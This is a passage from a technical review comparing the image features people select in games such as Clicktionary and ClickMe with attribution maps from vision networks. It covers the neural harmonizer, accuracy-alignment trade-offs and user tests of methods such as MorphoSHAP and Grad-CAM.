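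They also compared the players' maps with maps of visual saliency, which show what draws the eye when people view a picture with no particular task. Two of these came from computer models. The third came from Salicon, a dataset made by having people move a mouse over pictures as they viewed them freely. For this comparison, 12 more people played Clicktionary with pictures from Salicon.

| Clicktionary maps compared with | Rank correlation |
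|---|---|
| Other players, in the three experiments | 0.88, 0.79, 0.85 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.33 |
| Class activation mapping, in the first two experiments | 0.10, 0.06 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| Saliency computed from simple image properties | 0.00 |
| Saliency predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of eye fixations | 0.03 |
| Salicon | 0.14 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation was the only attribution method with a correlation significantly above zero. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies, but the low correlations may partly come from the attribution methods, since the figures for one network range from 0.03 to 0.33 depending on the method. The players' maps are also concentrated on small areas, so a map that spreads its scores over the whole object may correlate weakly with them even if it covers the right object.

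The low correlations with saliency show that people choosing features for a partner do not simply pick whatever catches the eye. This is consistent with the good results for gaze in the experiments with 5% of the image, because Müller and colleagues used deliberate gaze in those experiments.

Clicktionary cannot show whether people teach better than networks, because every round that Linsley and colleagues analysed had a human teacher. Lu and colleagues used no human teachers, and their results cannot be combined with Clicktionary's because the tasks and pictures differed. A direct comparison would need human and network teachers to uncover the same photographs for similar students under the same rules.

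### ClickMe replaces the student with a network

Clicktionary needed two people online at the same time, and Linsley and colleagues could not expand it beyond a few hundred images. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues therefore built ClickMe, a one-player game with a neural network as the partner (*Learning What and Where to Attend*, 2018). The player sees a photograph with its class written above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising that class. The network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) identifies the partner as VGG16.

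A round ends when the right class is among the network's five best guesses or when seven seconds have passed. Players get more points the faster the network succeeds. They paint patches of 14 by 14 pixels, but the network receives 21 by 21 pixels around each one, more than twice the area. The researchers enlarged the patches so that the network could recognise objects within a few seconds, which kept the game entertaining.

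ClickMe ran from February to September 2017, with 25 contests in which the best players won gift cards. Its 1,235 players painted an average of 380 photographs each and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs, or about 2.4 maps per photograph. Each Clicktionary map combines the choices of many pairs of players, so Fel and colleagues regard the Clicktionary data as more reliable. But because ClickMe is so large, researchers commonly use it as a record of human-selected features to compare and train networks, most recently in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

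After blurring to reduce noise, the maps of two randomly chosen players for the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58. For two players who had painted different photographs, the average was 0.18. This baseline measures the agreement that comes from habits unrelated to the particular picture, such as painting near the centre.

Players mostly chose parts of the object. For animals they nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, whose faces are hardly prominent. For vehicles they favoured the front, the wheels and the cockpit, and for tools the working part, such as the blade of a shovel. Zhang and colleagues left open whether people would choose differently if they were asked to help someone. ClickMe players had a partner to help and still showed little context. However, they also painted in a continuous trail, so context was as awkward to include as in Clicktionary.

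### Recognising animals at a glance

To check that the chosen features help people as well as a network, Linsley and colleagues ran a rapid recognition test. They recruited 120 people online and showed them 40 pictures of animals (birds, zebras, elephants and cats) and 40 of objects (tables, couches, refrigerators and umbrellas). Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds. Participants had 550 milliseconds from its appearance to decide whether it showed an animal, which left little time for anything beyond a first impression.

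Half of the participants saw the features that ranked highest in ClickMe maps, and the other half saw those that ranked highest in Salicon maps. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of these features and filled the rest of the picture with visual noise. They gave both kinds of map the same number of pixels for each picture. They moved the visible part to the centre of the screen so that participants would not have to search for it.

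Both groups performed at chance when less than 10% of the features were visible. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy once 40% of the features were visible, or 6% of the picture's pixels, which implies that all the ClickMe features together covered about 15% of the picture. The Salicon group, whose features were chosen by saliency, did not reach its best accuracy until it saw the whole picture.

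This test compared the parts people chose as informative with human visual saliency, not with a network's attribution map. It shows that the chosen parts help others more than parts that merely draw the eye, but not whether human-selected features are better than model-selected ones. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) correctly reports the finding as an advantage over saliency.

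Fel and colleagues later ran a similar test with 199 people and 200 photographs from Clicktionary. They wanted to compare how people and networks use the same features, so they showed only the parts of each photograph that people had selected, again without network-selected parts for comparison.

Saliency maps were also a fairly weak comparison. Salicon's participants had looked freely at pictures, while ClickMe players knew the class and had to pick out what identified it. The way the researchers prepared the pictures may have widened the gap. They grew one connected region from the highest-ranked pixel so that scattered fragments would not affect the result. If the most eye-catching point lay on something other than the animal, the region would have started in the wrong place. The task also suited ClickMe maps, because a face is enough to tell a zebra from a refrigerator, though someone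 who had to tell a zebra from a horse might learn more from its stripes.

### Whether a network partner biases the choices

A player trying to score points with a network might learn to paint what the network recognises rather than what a person would need. ClickMe maps would then be partly model-selected. Linsley and colleagues argue that players had little chance to learn this. The average player saw 380 photographs drawn from 1,000 classes, so most classes came up at most once, and players did not know how the game showed their patches to the network.

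The players' results support this reply. Among the 200 most frequent players, the network recognised 53.64% of the photographs in the first half of their rounds and 53.61% in the second half. It also did not do significantly better in their second ten rounds (52.2%) than in their first ten (49.3%). ClickMe and Clicktionary maps of the ten shared pictures correlated at 0.59, slightly higher than the correlation between maps from the two Clicktionary experiments. Replacing the human student with a network therefore changed the maps no more than recruiting new human pairs did, although this comparison uses only ten pictures.

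The absence of learning is good evidence that players did not adapt to the network. But even if players ignored it, the network could still have biased the maps by influencing how much of an object each one covers, because a round ended once the network recognised the object. For example, if it recognised a dog from the ears, the player never painted the muzzle, but if it recognised nothing, the player kept painting for seven seconds.

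If ClickMe players ignored the network they were partnered with, they were marking what they thought was informative under time pressure, which is close to what the workers did in 2019. That would make ClickMe a weaker test of what people choose for a partner. The network also failed in about half of the rounds, and the dataset includes the maps from those rounds. In Clicktionary, every solved round ended with a person naming the object, so the uncovered parts were enough for at least one person to recognize it.

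### Explaining a class to a learner

The partners in both games already knew the classes. People who teach a class to a beginner cannot count on the learner recognising a trunk as part of an elephant. In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked 62 people to explain in writing why each of 160 photographs belonged to its class. The 20 classes included zebras, lemons, sofas and harps. The researchers told participants to imagine a reader who knew nothing about the classes, such as a very young child.

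Two computer vision experts rated how well each explanation would teach a beginner to classify the picture, on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate group of 124 people did what was effectively a reveal test in words, reading the explanations without the pictures and trying to guess the class.

Explanations with more words for visible properties, such as "black and white stripes", were rated higher for teaching but led to fewer correct guesses. Explanations with nouns close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for a sofa, led to more correct guesses but were rated lower. A reader who knows what a chair is can guess "sofa" from that clue, but a beginner learns little from it about what a sofa looks like.

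The participants' eye movements differed in a similar way. Qi and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the participants into 47 who explored a wide area of each picture while explaining it and 15 who focused on the main object. *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper on the experiment, reports an average teaching rating of 4.4 for the explorers and 3.7 for the focused group, after adjusting for their command of English. Guessers named the right class from 53% of the explorers' explanations and 63% of the focused group's.

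A reveal test is closer to the guessing measure because its viewers already know the classes. A feature that helps them may be of little use to a beginner, and vice versa. The evidence about beginners is indirect, however, because it comes from two experts' ratings rather than from beginners using the explanations to learn. Most participants were also writing in a second language.

Qi and colleagues compared the participants' gaze when they explained the objects with their gaze when they had earlier named them in the same photographs. Their gaze ranged more widely during explanation. It was also more similar to attribution maps for ResNet-50, especially among the explorers. The researchers infer that attribution maps highlight everything relevant to a decision, as people do when they explain. A simpler possibility is that the maps and the explorers' gaze both cover a large area. Plain outlines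 of the objects matched the explorers' gaze better than Grad-CAM maps did, and about as well as maps from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the class probability changes. Only a corrected version of RISE did better than the outlines.

Other experiments have tested whether highlighting helps people learn. In *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise* (Roads, Mozer and Busey, 2016), novices learning to match fingerprints saw highlights appear, one after another, on the places where an expert had looked. The novices' own gaze became more like an expert's, even on prints they had not trained with. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018), a computer chose the highlights, marking the parts of each picture responsible for its class. On average, learners who saw these highlights classified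 new pictures better than learners taught with existing computer methods, which typically gave only the right label as feedback. The experiment did not compare the computer's highlights with those of a human teacher.

Human teachers would not normally limit themselves to highlights. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a summary of a study by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, reports that words and example pictures taught categories equally well when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, and that using both worked best. When teachers could produce only a little, words were more reliable. Clicktionary and ClickMe allowed no words, so their maps record what people point to when they have no other way to help.

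## Are more accurate networks closer to people's choices

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that networks closer to human selections tend to generalise better, but they compared only three networks. In 2022, however, Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with the human maps from ClickMe and Clicktionary and found that, among the best networks of the time, the networks' maps became less like people's as accuracy on ImageNet rose.

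### How the 84 networks scored

For each photograph, the researchers computed a gradient map, which shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's class score. This method, one of the oldest for attribution, is fast and has no settings to tune, so they could apply it to all 84 networks in the same way. They then calculated the rank correlation between the gradient map and the average map from the ClickMe players who had painted that photograph.

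The players did not agree perfectly with each other either. Maps from random halves of the group had an average correlation of 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's average correlation by this figure:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\text{mean rank correlation between network and human maps}}{0.66}$$

An alignment of 100% would mean that a network resembled the players as closely as one half of the players resembled the other. The closest network, DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, reached 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, was the most accurate at 85.8% but had an alignment of only 22%. BagNet33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%, so low accuracy did not always produce human-like maps. Fel and colleagues' claim is about the best alignment that networks achieved at each level of accuracy, which fell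 as accuracy rose beyond that of DenseNet121.

The researchers also tested a map that is the same for every photograph. They averaged all the ClickMe maps, which gives a smooth blob near the centre, and compared this average with the map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the blob. This shows how low the scores are, but the other networks may still have used the object. Gradient maps are grainy, and grain lowers a rank correlation even when the map highlights the right area. The blob has no grain to lower its score.

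Clicktionary maps produced a similar trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Across the networks, alignment with one set of human maps had a correlation of 0.77 with alignment with the other.

### Deciding from part of the important region

A network could highlight the same parts as people but use them differently. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a test with 199 people to compare how much of the important region people and networks needed to make a decision.

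The greyscale photographs showed five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle. As in the earlier recognition test with ClickMe maps, participants quickly decided whether a partly visible picture contained an animal. They saw between 1% and 100% of the region that Clicktionary players had selected, surrounded by visual noise. The time limit is 550 milliseconds in the main text and 650 in the appendix. The networks received the same pictures, and their answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of their 1,000 classes was an animal. Because people made mistakes under time pressure even with full photographs, the researchers scaled each observer's accuracy by its accuracy on full photographs.

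A standard vision transformer (ViT) needed more of the important region than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. Across all the networks, the more accurate ones again tended to be less like people. BagNet33 was the closest to people, but it processes small patches separately and adds up their evidence, so it probably loses little when the surroundings are missing. Its similarity to people here may come from that design rather than from a human-like way of seeing.

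This test is useful because it doesn't depend on gradient maps, but the noise it uses as filler is also a problem. The networks had not learned to recognise fragments surrounded by noise, and newer networks may simply cope worse with such pictures. The results agreed only partly with the other two measures. Excluding networks specially trained to match people, alignment in this test correlated with ClickMe alignment at 0.51 and with Clicktionary alignment at 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

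### Three networks against 84

The 2019 and 2022 results can both be correct if similarity to people first rises with accuracy and then falls. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) found this pattern in a large public collection of networks. Alignment with ClickMe peaked at a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. Alignment then dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Given this pattern, a sample of three networks can show a rise or a fall depending on which three the researchers pick.

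The two studies also used different measures. Precision at 5, used in 2019, ignores the order in which people ranked the segments, while a rank correlation over pixels depends on how similarly the network and people order the whole picture. Even within the 2019 study, Inception looked much less human-like on weighted tau than on precision. SHAP values for segments also smooth out the pixel-level variation that lowers the scores of gradient maps. Neither study applied the other's method to its own networks, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the measures.

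Later work supports a decline in agreement with people as accuracy rises, but the relationship is not simple. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and checked whether the attacks changed the parts of the image that ClickMe players had painted. More accurate networks needed larger changes before they made a mistake, but those changes matched the human maps less well. The rank correlation between accuracy and this match was -0.53, so accuracy left much of the variation unexplained. Transformers matched the maps less well than convolutional networks on average, which suggests that part of the trend reflects a change in design.

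The training goal can also affect how closely a network resembles people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trained 11 versions of one network on the same images. They ranged from one that learned only to assign labels to one that learned only to model what images look like. ClickMe alignment was highest with a mix that put 30% of the weight on modelling images.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The best networks may have found useful evidence that people do not use, or they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often appear with a class. The researchers consider shortcuts at least as likely, partly because many ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous. If the networks do rely on shortcuts, some of the gain in accuracy would disappear on photographs that lack them.

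All four papers that report or refine this trend use ClickMe, and the neuroscientist Thomas Serre is an author of each. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent replications would be.

### Objections to gradient maps

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the image, which may reveal little about what the network's score depends on. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Strikes Back* that gradients often vanish when the score is close to its maximum. If more accurate networks produce such scores more often, their gradient maps could become less informative even if the networks relied on the same parts of the image as people.

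Muzellec and colleagues also traced much of the grain in gradient maps to the architecture. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The gradient then flows back only to that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the pattern does not come from training. Filtering out the fine detail, with a cut-off adjusted to each network, improved the maps' results in insertion and deletion tests. A comparison of unfiltered maps across 84 networks may therefore partly measure how much grain each architecture produces.

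Fel and colleagues have a partial reply, because the trade-off remained when they shrank the human and network maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out much of the fine detail. The 2025 comparison used smoothed gradients and also found a decline. But neither method adjusts the filter to each network, which Muzellec and colleagues recommend. The attacks in *Adversarial Alignment* do not resolve the question either, because the software uses gradients to find them.

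Which network is closest to people can also depend on the attribution method. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, fine-tuned three networks on photographs with outlined objects and recorded how often the region with the highest attribution fell on the object. They used three attribution methods, RISE, LIMA and a gradient-based method. LIMA searches for a small set of segments that preserves the network's answer. The gradient-based method was Grad-CAM for ResNet-101 and a related method for the other two networks.

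| Network | Accuracy (%) | RISE hits (%) | Gradient-based hits (%) | LIMA hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62 | 24 | 34 | 46 |
| ViT | 54 | 38 | 34 | 49 |
| ResNet-101 | 41 | 40 | 38 | 45 |

With RISE, the most accurate network hit the object least often and the least accurate one most often. With LIMA, the differences were within the variation between training runs. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, as they were in 2019, but these results show that whether a trend appears can depend on the attribution method.

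The ClickMe maps also mostly leave out context. A network that recognises a lighthouse partly from the sea gets a lower alignment score, even if people use the sea too. The score therefore measures similarity to what players painted, which may differ from what people need for recognition.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues next tried to make networks match people without losing accuracy. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between a network's gradient map and the human map. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

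$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(\phi))^+\right\|_2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The loss is the sum of the distance between the two maps, the usual classification error, and a standard penalty on large parameters. The network's gradient map is g and the human map is φ. Pᵢ is the map at the i-th of N scales. Each scale is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before, so the network does not have to match imprecise human painting pixel by pixel. The function z shifts and rescales a map to mean zero and standard deviation one. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to areas that are more important than average. The parameters are θ, and the two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

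Suppose a map has only four cells, for a dog's face, its body, the grass and the sky. The human map is (4, 0, 0, 0), and the network's is (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0). After rescaling and setting negative values to zero, they become about (1.73, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The distance between them is about 1.24. Training can reduce this distance by making the network's score less sensitive to the grass. Multiplying either original map by ten wouldn't change the distance, so the network can't reduce it just by making all its gradients smaller.

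The researchers trained four networks on ImageNet in this way, using ClickMe maps where they existed and only the classification error for the other photographs. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. For VGG16 and ResNet-50, the same training recipe without the map penalty only matched published accuracy. The researchers did not report this check for the ViT, so the recipe may have contributed to its gain in accuracy.

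Linsley and colleagues later gave figures for 14 harmonised networks, including several versions of two designs with different penalty strengths:

| Harmonised network | Accuracy (%) | Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, six versions | 75.4–75.9 | 71.1–74.5 |
| ViT | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 45.0 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.5 | 52.3 |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 78.1–78.6 | 45.3–59.0 |

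All these networks were more aligned than DenseNet121, the most aligned of the original 84. But apart from VGG16, the more accurate designs were still less aligned. For MaxViT Tiny, increasing the penalty strength from 1 to 10 raised alignment by about 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. Harmonisation improved alignment but did not clearly remove the trade-off between alignment and accuracy. None of these networks came near the 85.8% accuracy of the best network in the 2022 comparison. Fel and colleagues said that harmonising the largest models might require more human maps.

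#### Whether the network itself changes

The penalty acts directly on the gradient map, so a better match in that map is expected. It matters more whether the network now relies on the parts that people chose, and Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments with clothes give reason to doubt that it does. In those experiments, a similar penalty improved the maps but hardly reduced the networks' reliance on misleading cues.

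Fel and colleagues also examined the ViT's attention map. A transformer uses attention weights to control how much information each patch receives from the others, and one can combine these weights across layers into a map. The correlation between this map and the ClickMe maps was 0.38 for the harmonised ViT and 0.393 for the ordinary one, so harmonisation barely changed it. The researchers infer that harmonisation changed how the network turns visual information into a decision, not how it distributes attention.

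Their test with partly visible animals and vehicles supports this. The harmonised ViT's accuracy rose with the visible area much as people's did, although it was not trained on this task. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, harmonised networks also better predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. These results suggest that the penalty affected more than the appearance of the gradient map, but they do not show that the networks relied less on context. A test with altered backgrounds could have measured that directly.

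### Training with object outlines

ClickMe maps exist for only part of ImageNet. Object outlines are another source of human guidance, although they mark the whole object rather than the parts people find most informative. Older methods penalise all evidence outside the outline. When Chen and colleagues applied two such methods to a ViT on 919 ImageNet classes, the region with the highest attribution fell on the object more often, but accuracy dropped from 79% to about 70%.

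Their method is more selective. It uses LIMA every tenth training step to rank segments of photographs that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. It penalises the top segment only if that segment lies outside the outline, and penalises later segments outside the outline only if they add to the evidence for the class. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for all three networks on both datasets, by an average of 4.5 points.

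Much of this gain did not require attribution maps. In a control condition, the researchers used the same outlines to remove the background from some training photographs, without penalizing the maps, and average accuracy rose by 3.5 points. The averages depend heavily on one case, ResNet-101 on a dataset where ordinary fine-tuning had worked badly. Without that case, removing backgrounds gave about half the benefit of the full method. Chen and colleagues caution that overlap between a map and an outline does not prove that the network relies on the object.

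### Whether harmonised maps help people

Fel and colleagues did not test whether the maps of harmonised networks help people to classify images, and no later experiment appears to have done so. This gap is notable because the method was developed after attribution maps had proved of little use to people trying to understand networks in complex cases, as Fel (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*. One hypothesis was that the networks themselves needed to reason more like people, and the harmonizer was an attempt to make them do so.

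A reveal test could compare maps from an ordinary and a harmonised version of the same network. The harmonised version's maps might well help people more, since they resemble ClickMe maps, and people recognised animals sooner from the parts ClickMe players chose than from parts that were merely eye-catching. But the maps could help by copying human choices even if the network relied on something else, so the researchers would also have to test whether the maps show what the network uses.

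The nearest evidence comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people examples of what activates an internal feature of a network, then asked them to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph. Across six vision transformers, including the recent models DINOv3 and SigLIP, people did not do noticeably better with networks whose maps were closer to human ones (correlation 0.14). With only six networks, the study could reliably detect only a very strong relationship, and none of the networks had gone through harmonisation.

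## How the shape of the highlighted region changes what people recognise

To test whether people can recognise an image from a network's features, researchers must first turn an attribution map into visible pieces. The size and outline of these pieces depend largely on the attribution method. The types of scene people failed to recognise differed between Grad-CAM's blobs and XRAI's sharply outlined regions, although both came from the same network. Reveal tests that compare attribution methods help to separate what a network relies on from how it is shown to people.

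In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) ran such a test on a new method that divides an image into shapes instead of pixels or segments. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with two other methods related to SHAP, PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT.

### Four ways to divide a photograph

MorphoSHAP finds its shapes by brightness. At each brightness level, the software marks all pixels darker than that level and, separately, all pixels at least as bright. It then fills any holes in each connected patch of marked pixels, and the filled patch becomes a shape. The shapes from all levels form a "tree of shapes", in which any two shapes are either separate or nested, like a dark window in a bright tower. The software drops shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already kept.

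Each remaining shape counts as one feature in the Shapley formula given earlier. MorphoSHAP estimates the values with Kernel SHAP, using 1,024 samples and a grey filler. A pixel is visible whenever at least one shape containing it is switched on, so showing a shape also shows any shapes nested inside it. Suppose a network's lighthouse score is 0.1 with both shapes hidden, 0.3 with only the window visible, and 0.9 with the tower visible, window included. The window adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the tower, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.1. The tower's is 0.7. The attribution map adds up the values of all shapes that contain a pixel, so the window's pixels get 0.8 and the rest of the tower 0.7. The window therefore looks like the most important part of the image, although its own value is only 0.1.

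Pixels outside all the shapes stay visible in every run. They can never receive credit, even if the network relies on them.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name. Like PartitionSHAP, the method uses a tree in which every region splits into two smaller ones. To save network runs, both methods approximate the full Shapley calculation with the Owen value. This averages a region's contribution when the other half of the split is entirely hidden and when it is entirely visible, and ignores cases in which the other half is partly visible. The software keeps splitting the region with the highest score until it has used up its budget of network runs.

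The two methods differ in where they split. PartitionSHAP cuts every rectangle in half across its longer side, whatever the picture shows. ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom up, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

$$d = C \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{P}$$

C is the sum of the squared colour ranges of the merged region, A is its area and P is its perimeter. Small, compact areas of similar colour therefore merge first, and the borders tend to follow the edges of objects.

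### The MorphoSHAP user test

The 43 participants each saw 20 photographs, five for each method, from a pool of 150 ImageNet photographs of different classes. Each photograph was masked except for its most important part, and the attribution map appeared next to it. Participants chose from four classes or answered "not sure". Each technical class name was followed by a simpler one, as in "Schipperke (Dog)".

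They then saw the whole photograph with its label and all four maps, and picked the one or two maps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. The study therefore measured preferences rather than numerical ratings.

| Method | Form of the regions | Correct answers (%) | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Blurry blobs | 91.7 | 15.2 |
| MorphoSHAP | Shapes found by brightness | 89.7 | 60.1 |
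| ShapBPT | Areas of similar colour | 85.6 | 24.6 |
| PartitionSHAP | Rectangles | 81.6 | Not given |

The statistically significant difference in accuracy only shows that the four methods were not all equal. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improved recognition, but Grad-CAM scored highest. The paper reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 photographs each make 860. With either total, Grad-CAM's two-point lead over MorphoSHAP could easily be chance. Grad-CAM's ten-point lead over PartitionSHAP and MorphoSHAP's eight-point lead over it are less likely to be chance.

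PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT give the cleanest comparison of region shapes, because they assign credit by the same rule and differ mainly in how they divide the image. People did four points better with ShapBPT's regions, which follow colours, than with PartitionSHAP's rectangles. This is consistent with region shape making a difference, but in a study this small, a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

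People's preferences did not match how well they recognised the images. Grad-CAM had the highest recognition rate, but participants chose MorphoSHAP about four times as often. Rashid and colleagues had asked 20 people to rank maps from four methods by how well they helped them understand the network's prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and PartitionSHAP in 6%. The researchers' own method came first in both studies, but participants in both also preferred ShapBPT to Grad-CAM. People may like maps with sharp outlines because they seem precise, even when a blurry one helps at least as much.

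### Whether matching the area favoured MorphoSHAP

For each photograph, Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the visible area the same across methods so that none gained an advantage by showing more. They revealed the single most important shape for MorphoSHAP and, for the other methods, enough of the highest-scoring pixels to cover the same area.

The area limit probably favoured MorphoSHAP somewhat, because it could cut through the other methods' regions, while MorphoSHAP's region always ended at its own border. ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP give all pixels in an undivided region the same score, so if only part of a region fitted within the limit, the choice of pixels was arbitrary. The paper does not explain how the software chose them.

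The rule also put MorphoSHAP at a disadvantage because it could show only one shape. If a lighthouse's tower and lamp were separate shapes, participants saw only one of them, while Grad-CAM could highlight parts of both within the same area. Grad-CAM did well even though another method set its area, so the rule did not determine the result. Repeating the test with each method setting the area in turn would show how much the rule mattered.

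The attribution map next to the masked photograph is another problem, because it may have given more information about shape for some methods than for others, even though the visible area was the same for all of them. MorphoSHAP's map combines all its shapes, so it may have shown the outline of the whole object even when only one part was visible in the photograph.

### Connected regions and scattered pixels

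The 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, compared highlighted regions that differed more in shape. Besides Grad-CAM, they used three methods that score individual pixels. The first was the plain gradient, which Fel and colleagues later used to compare 84 networks. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. The third, Guided Backpropagation, lets only positive signals pass back through the network, which tends to highlight edges. The pictures covered 30 classes of food and 95 of animals, with ten pictures per class. Ten workers judged each combination of picture and method.

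The researchers also ran automated tests on the network, similar to the insertion and deletion tests described earlier. A higher score is better when they kept only the top-ranked pixels, and a lower score is better when they removed those pixels. Each cell gives the result for food and then for animals:

| Method | People | Network, top pixels kept | Network, top pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
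| Grad-CAM | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.47 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Plain gradient | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| Random pixels | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.14 |

People did best with Grad-CAM on both sets of pictures. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because its coarse map produces mostly connected regions when stretched over the picture. This is plausible, since a patch of fur is easier to make out than the same number of pixels scattered over a dog. But Lu and colleagues did not vary connectedness separately from location, and Grad-CAM may also have located the animal or dish better than the other methods did. Scattering the pixels within Grad-CAM's regions, or blurring the other maps to the same coarseness, would have tested the explanation.

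The automated tests ranked the methods differently from people and from each other. The test that kept the top pixels came closest to the human ranking and also put Grad-CAM first. When the researchers removed the top pixels, Grad-CAM came last of the four methods, and for food it did worse than random pixels. Two further tests, which retrained the network on altered pictures, did not reproduce the human ranking either.

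The shape of the regions may also explain part of this disagreement. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole picture, while removing one connected region leaves the rest intact. Lu and colleagues compare removing scattered pixels to adding noise, which can mislead a network by itself. Scattered maps can therefore do well in a removal test because their pixels are spread out, which is also why people struggle with them.

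In the MorphoSHAP study, insertion scores and human recognition were similarly mismatched. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the highest human recognition rate of the four methods in the user test but the lowest insertion score, 0.69 compared with 0.88 for MorphoSHAP. These scores are not fully comparable, because the insertion test restored whole shapes for MorphoSHAP, and one large shape can restore much of the picture in a single step.

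Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) studied a different task in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asking 166 participants to use attribution maps to estimate how accurately a network classified images. Grad-CAM helped participants most, even though Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores.

### Edges

Of the three methods Lu and colleagues tested that highlight scattered pixels, people did best with Guided Backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, found the same advantage with 62 people telling angry faces from happy ones. The software uncovered each face in ten steps, from 5% to 60% of the pixels. People were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation and least accurate with the plain gradient, especially when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's accuracy on the same masked faces gave no clear ranking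 of the methods.

The advantage may come from the edges themselves, regardless of what the network relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising a network's parameters changed plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps but left Guided Backpropagation's maps largely the same. If a map would look much the same for an untrained network, people's success with it is weak evidence of what the trained network uses.

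In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested the effect of edges without using an attribution method. They reduced pictures of everyday objects to fragments placed along the contours. One group of 25 people saw the fragments as dots, and another 25 saw them as short lines that followed the direction of the contour. Both groups saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 names. People recognised the objects much better from lines than from dots, by almost two standard deviations. The number of fragments was the same, so the improvement came from the direction of the lines alone.

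### Why single pixels are poor features for people

Ranking single pixels leaves out some of what identifies a handwritten digit. Lin and Fukuyama trained a convolutional network and two models based on decision trees on 20,000 digits, then calculated SHAP values for each pixel in 5,000 others. They expected images of the same digit to have similar SHAP values. The network's values formed separate groups only for the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9, and those for the other digits overlapped. Yet the network was the most accurate of the three models, at 98%.

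The researchers explain that a convolutional network detects strokes and curves wherever they appear, while SHAP assigns credit to fixed pixel positions. If one person writes a "1" with a stroke two pixels wide and another writes the same stroke three pixels further to the right, the strokes share no pixels. The lists of important pixels would then not overlap, even though the network and any human reader had used the same stroke.

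Lin and Fukuyama's result concerns comparisons between images, and they did not test people. But it also suggests a difficulty within a single image. A person recognises a digit by how its pixels line up, and the pixels ranked most important can come from several strokes without showing enough of any one stroke.

MorphoSHAP tries to make images comparable by naming each shape, for example as a small circle or a large elongated structure. These names stay the same when the shape moves, but they are not always right. On about 500 photographs of traffic signs, the software found and correctly named the sign's shape 74% of the time.

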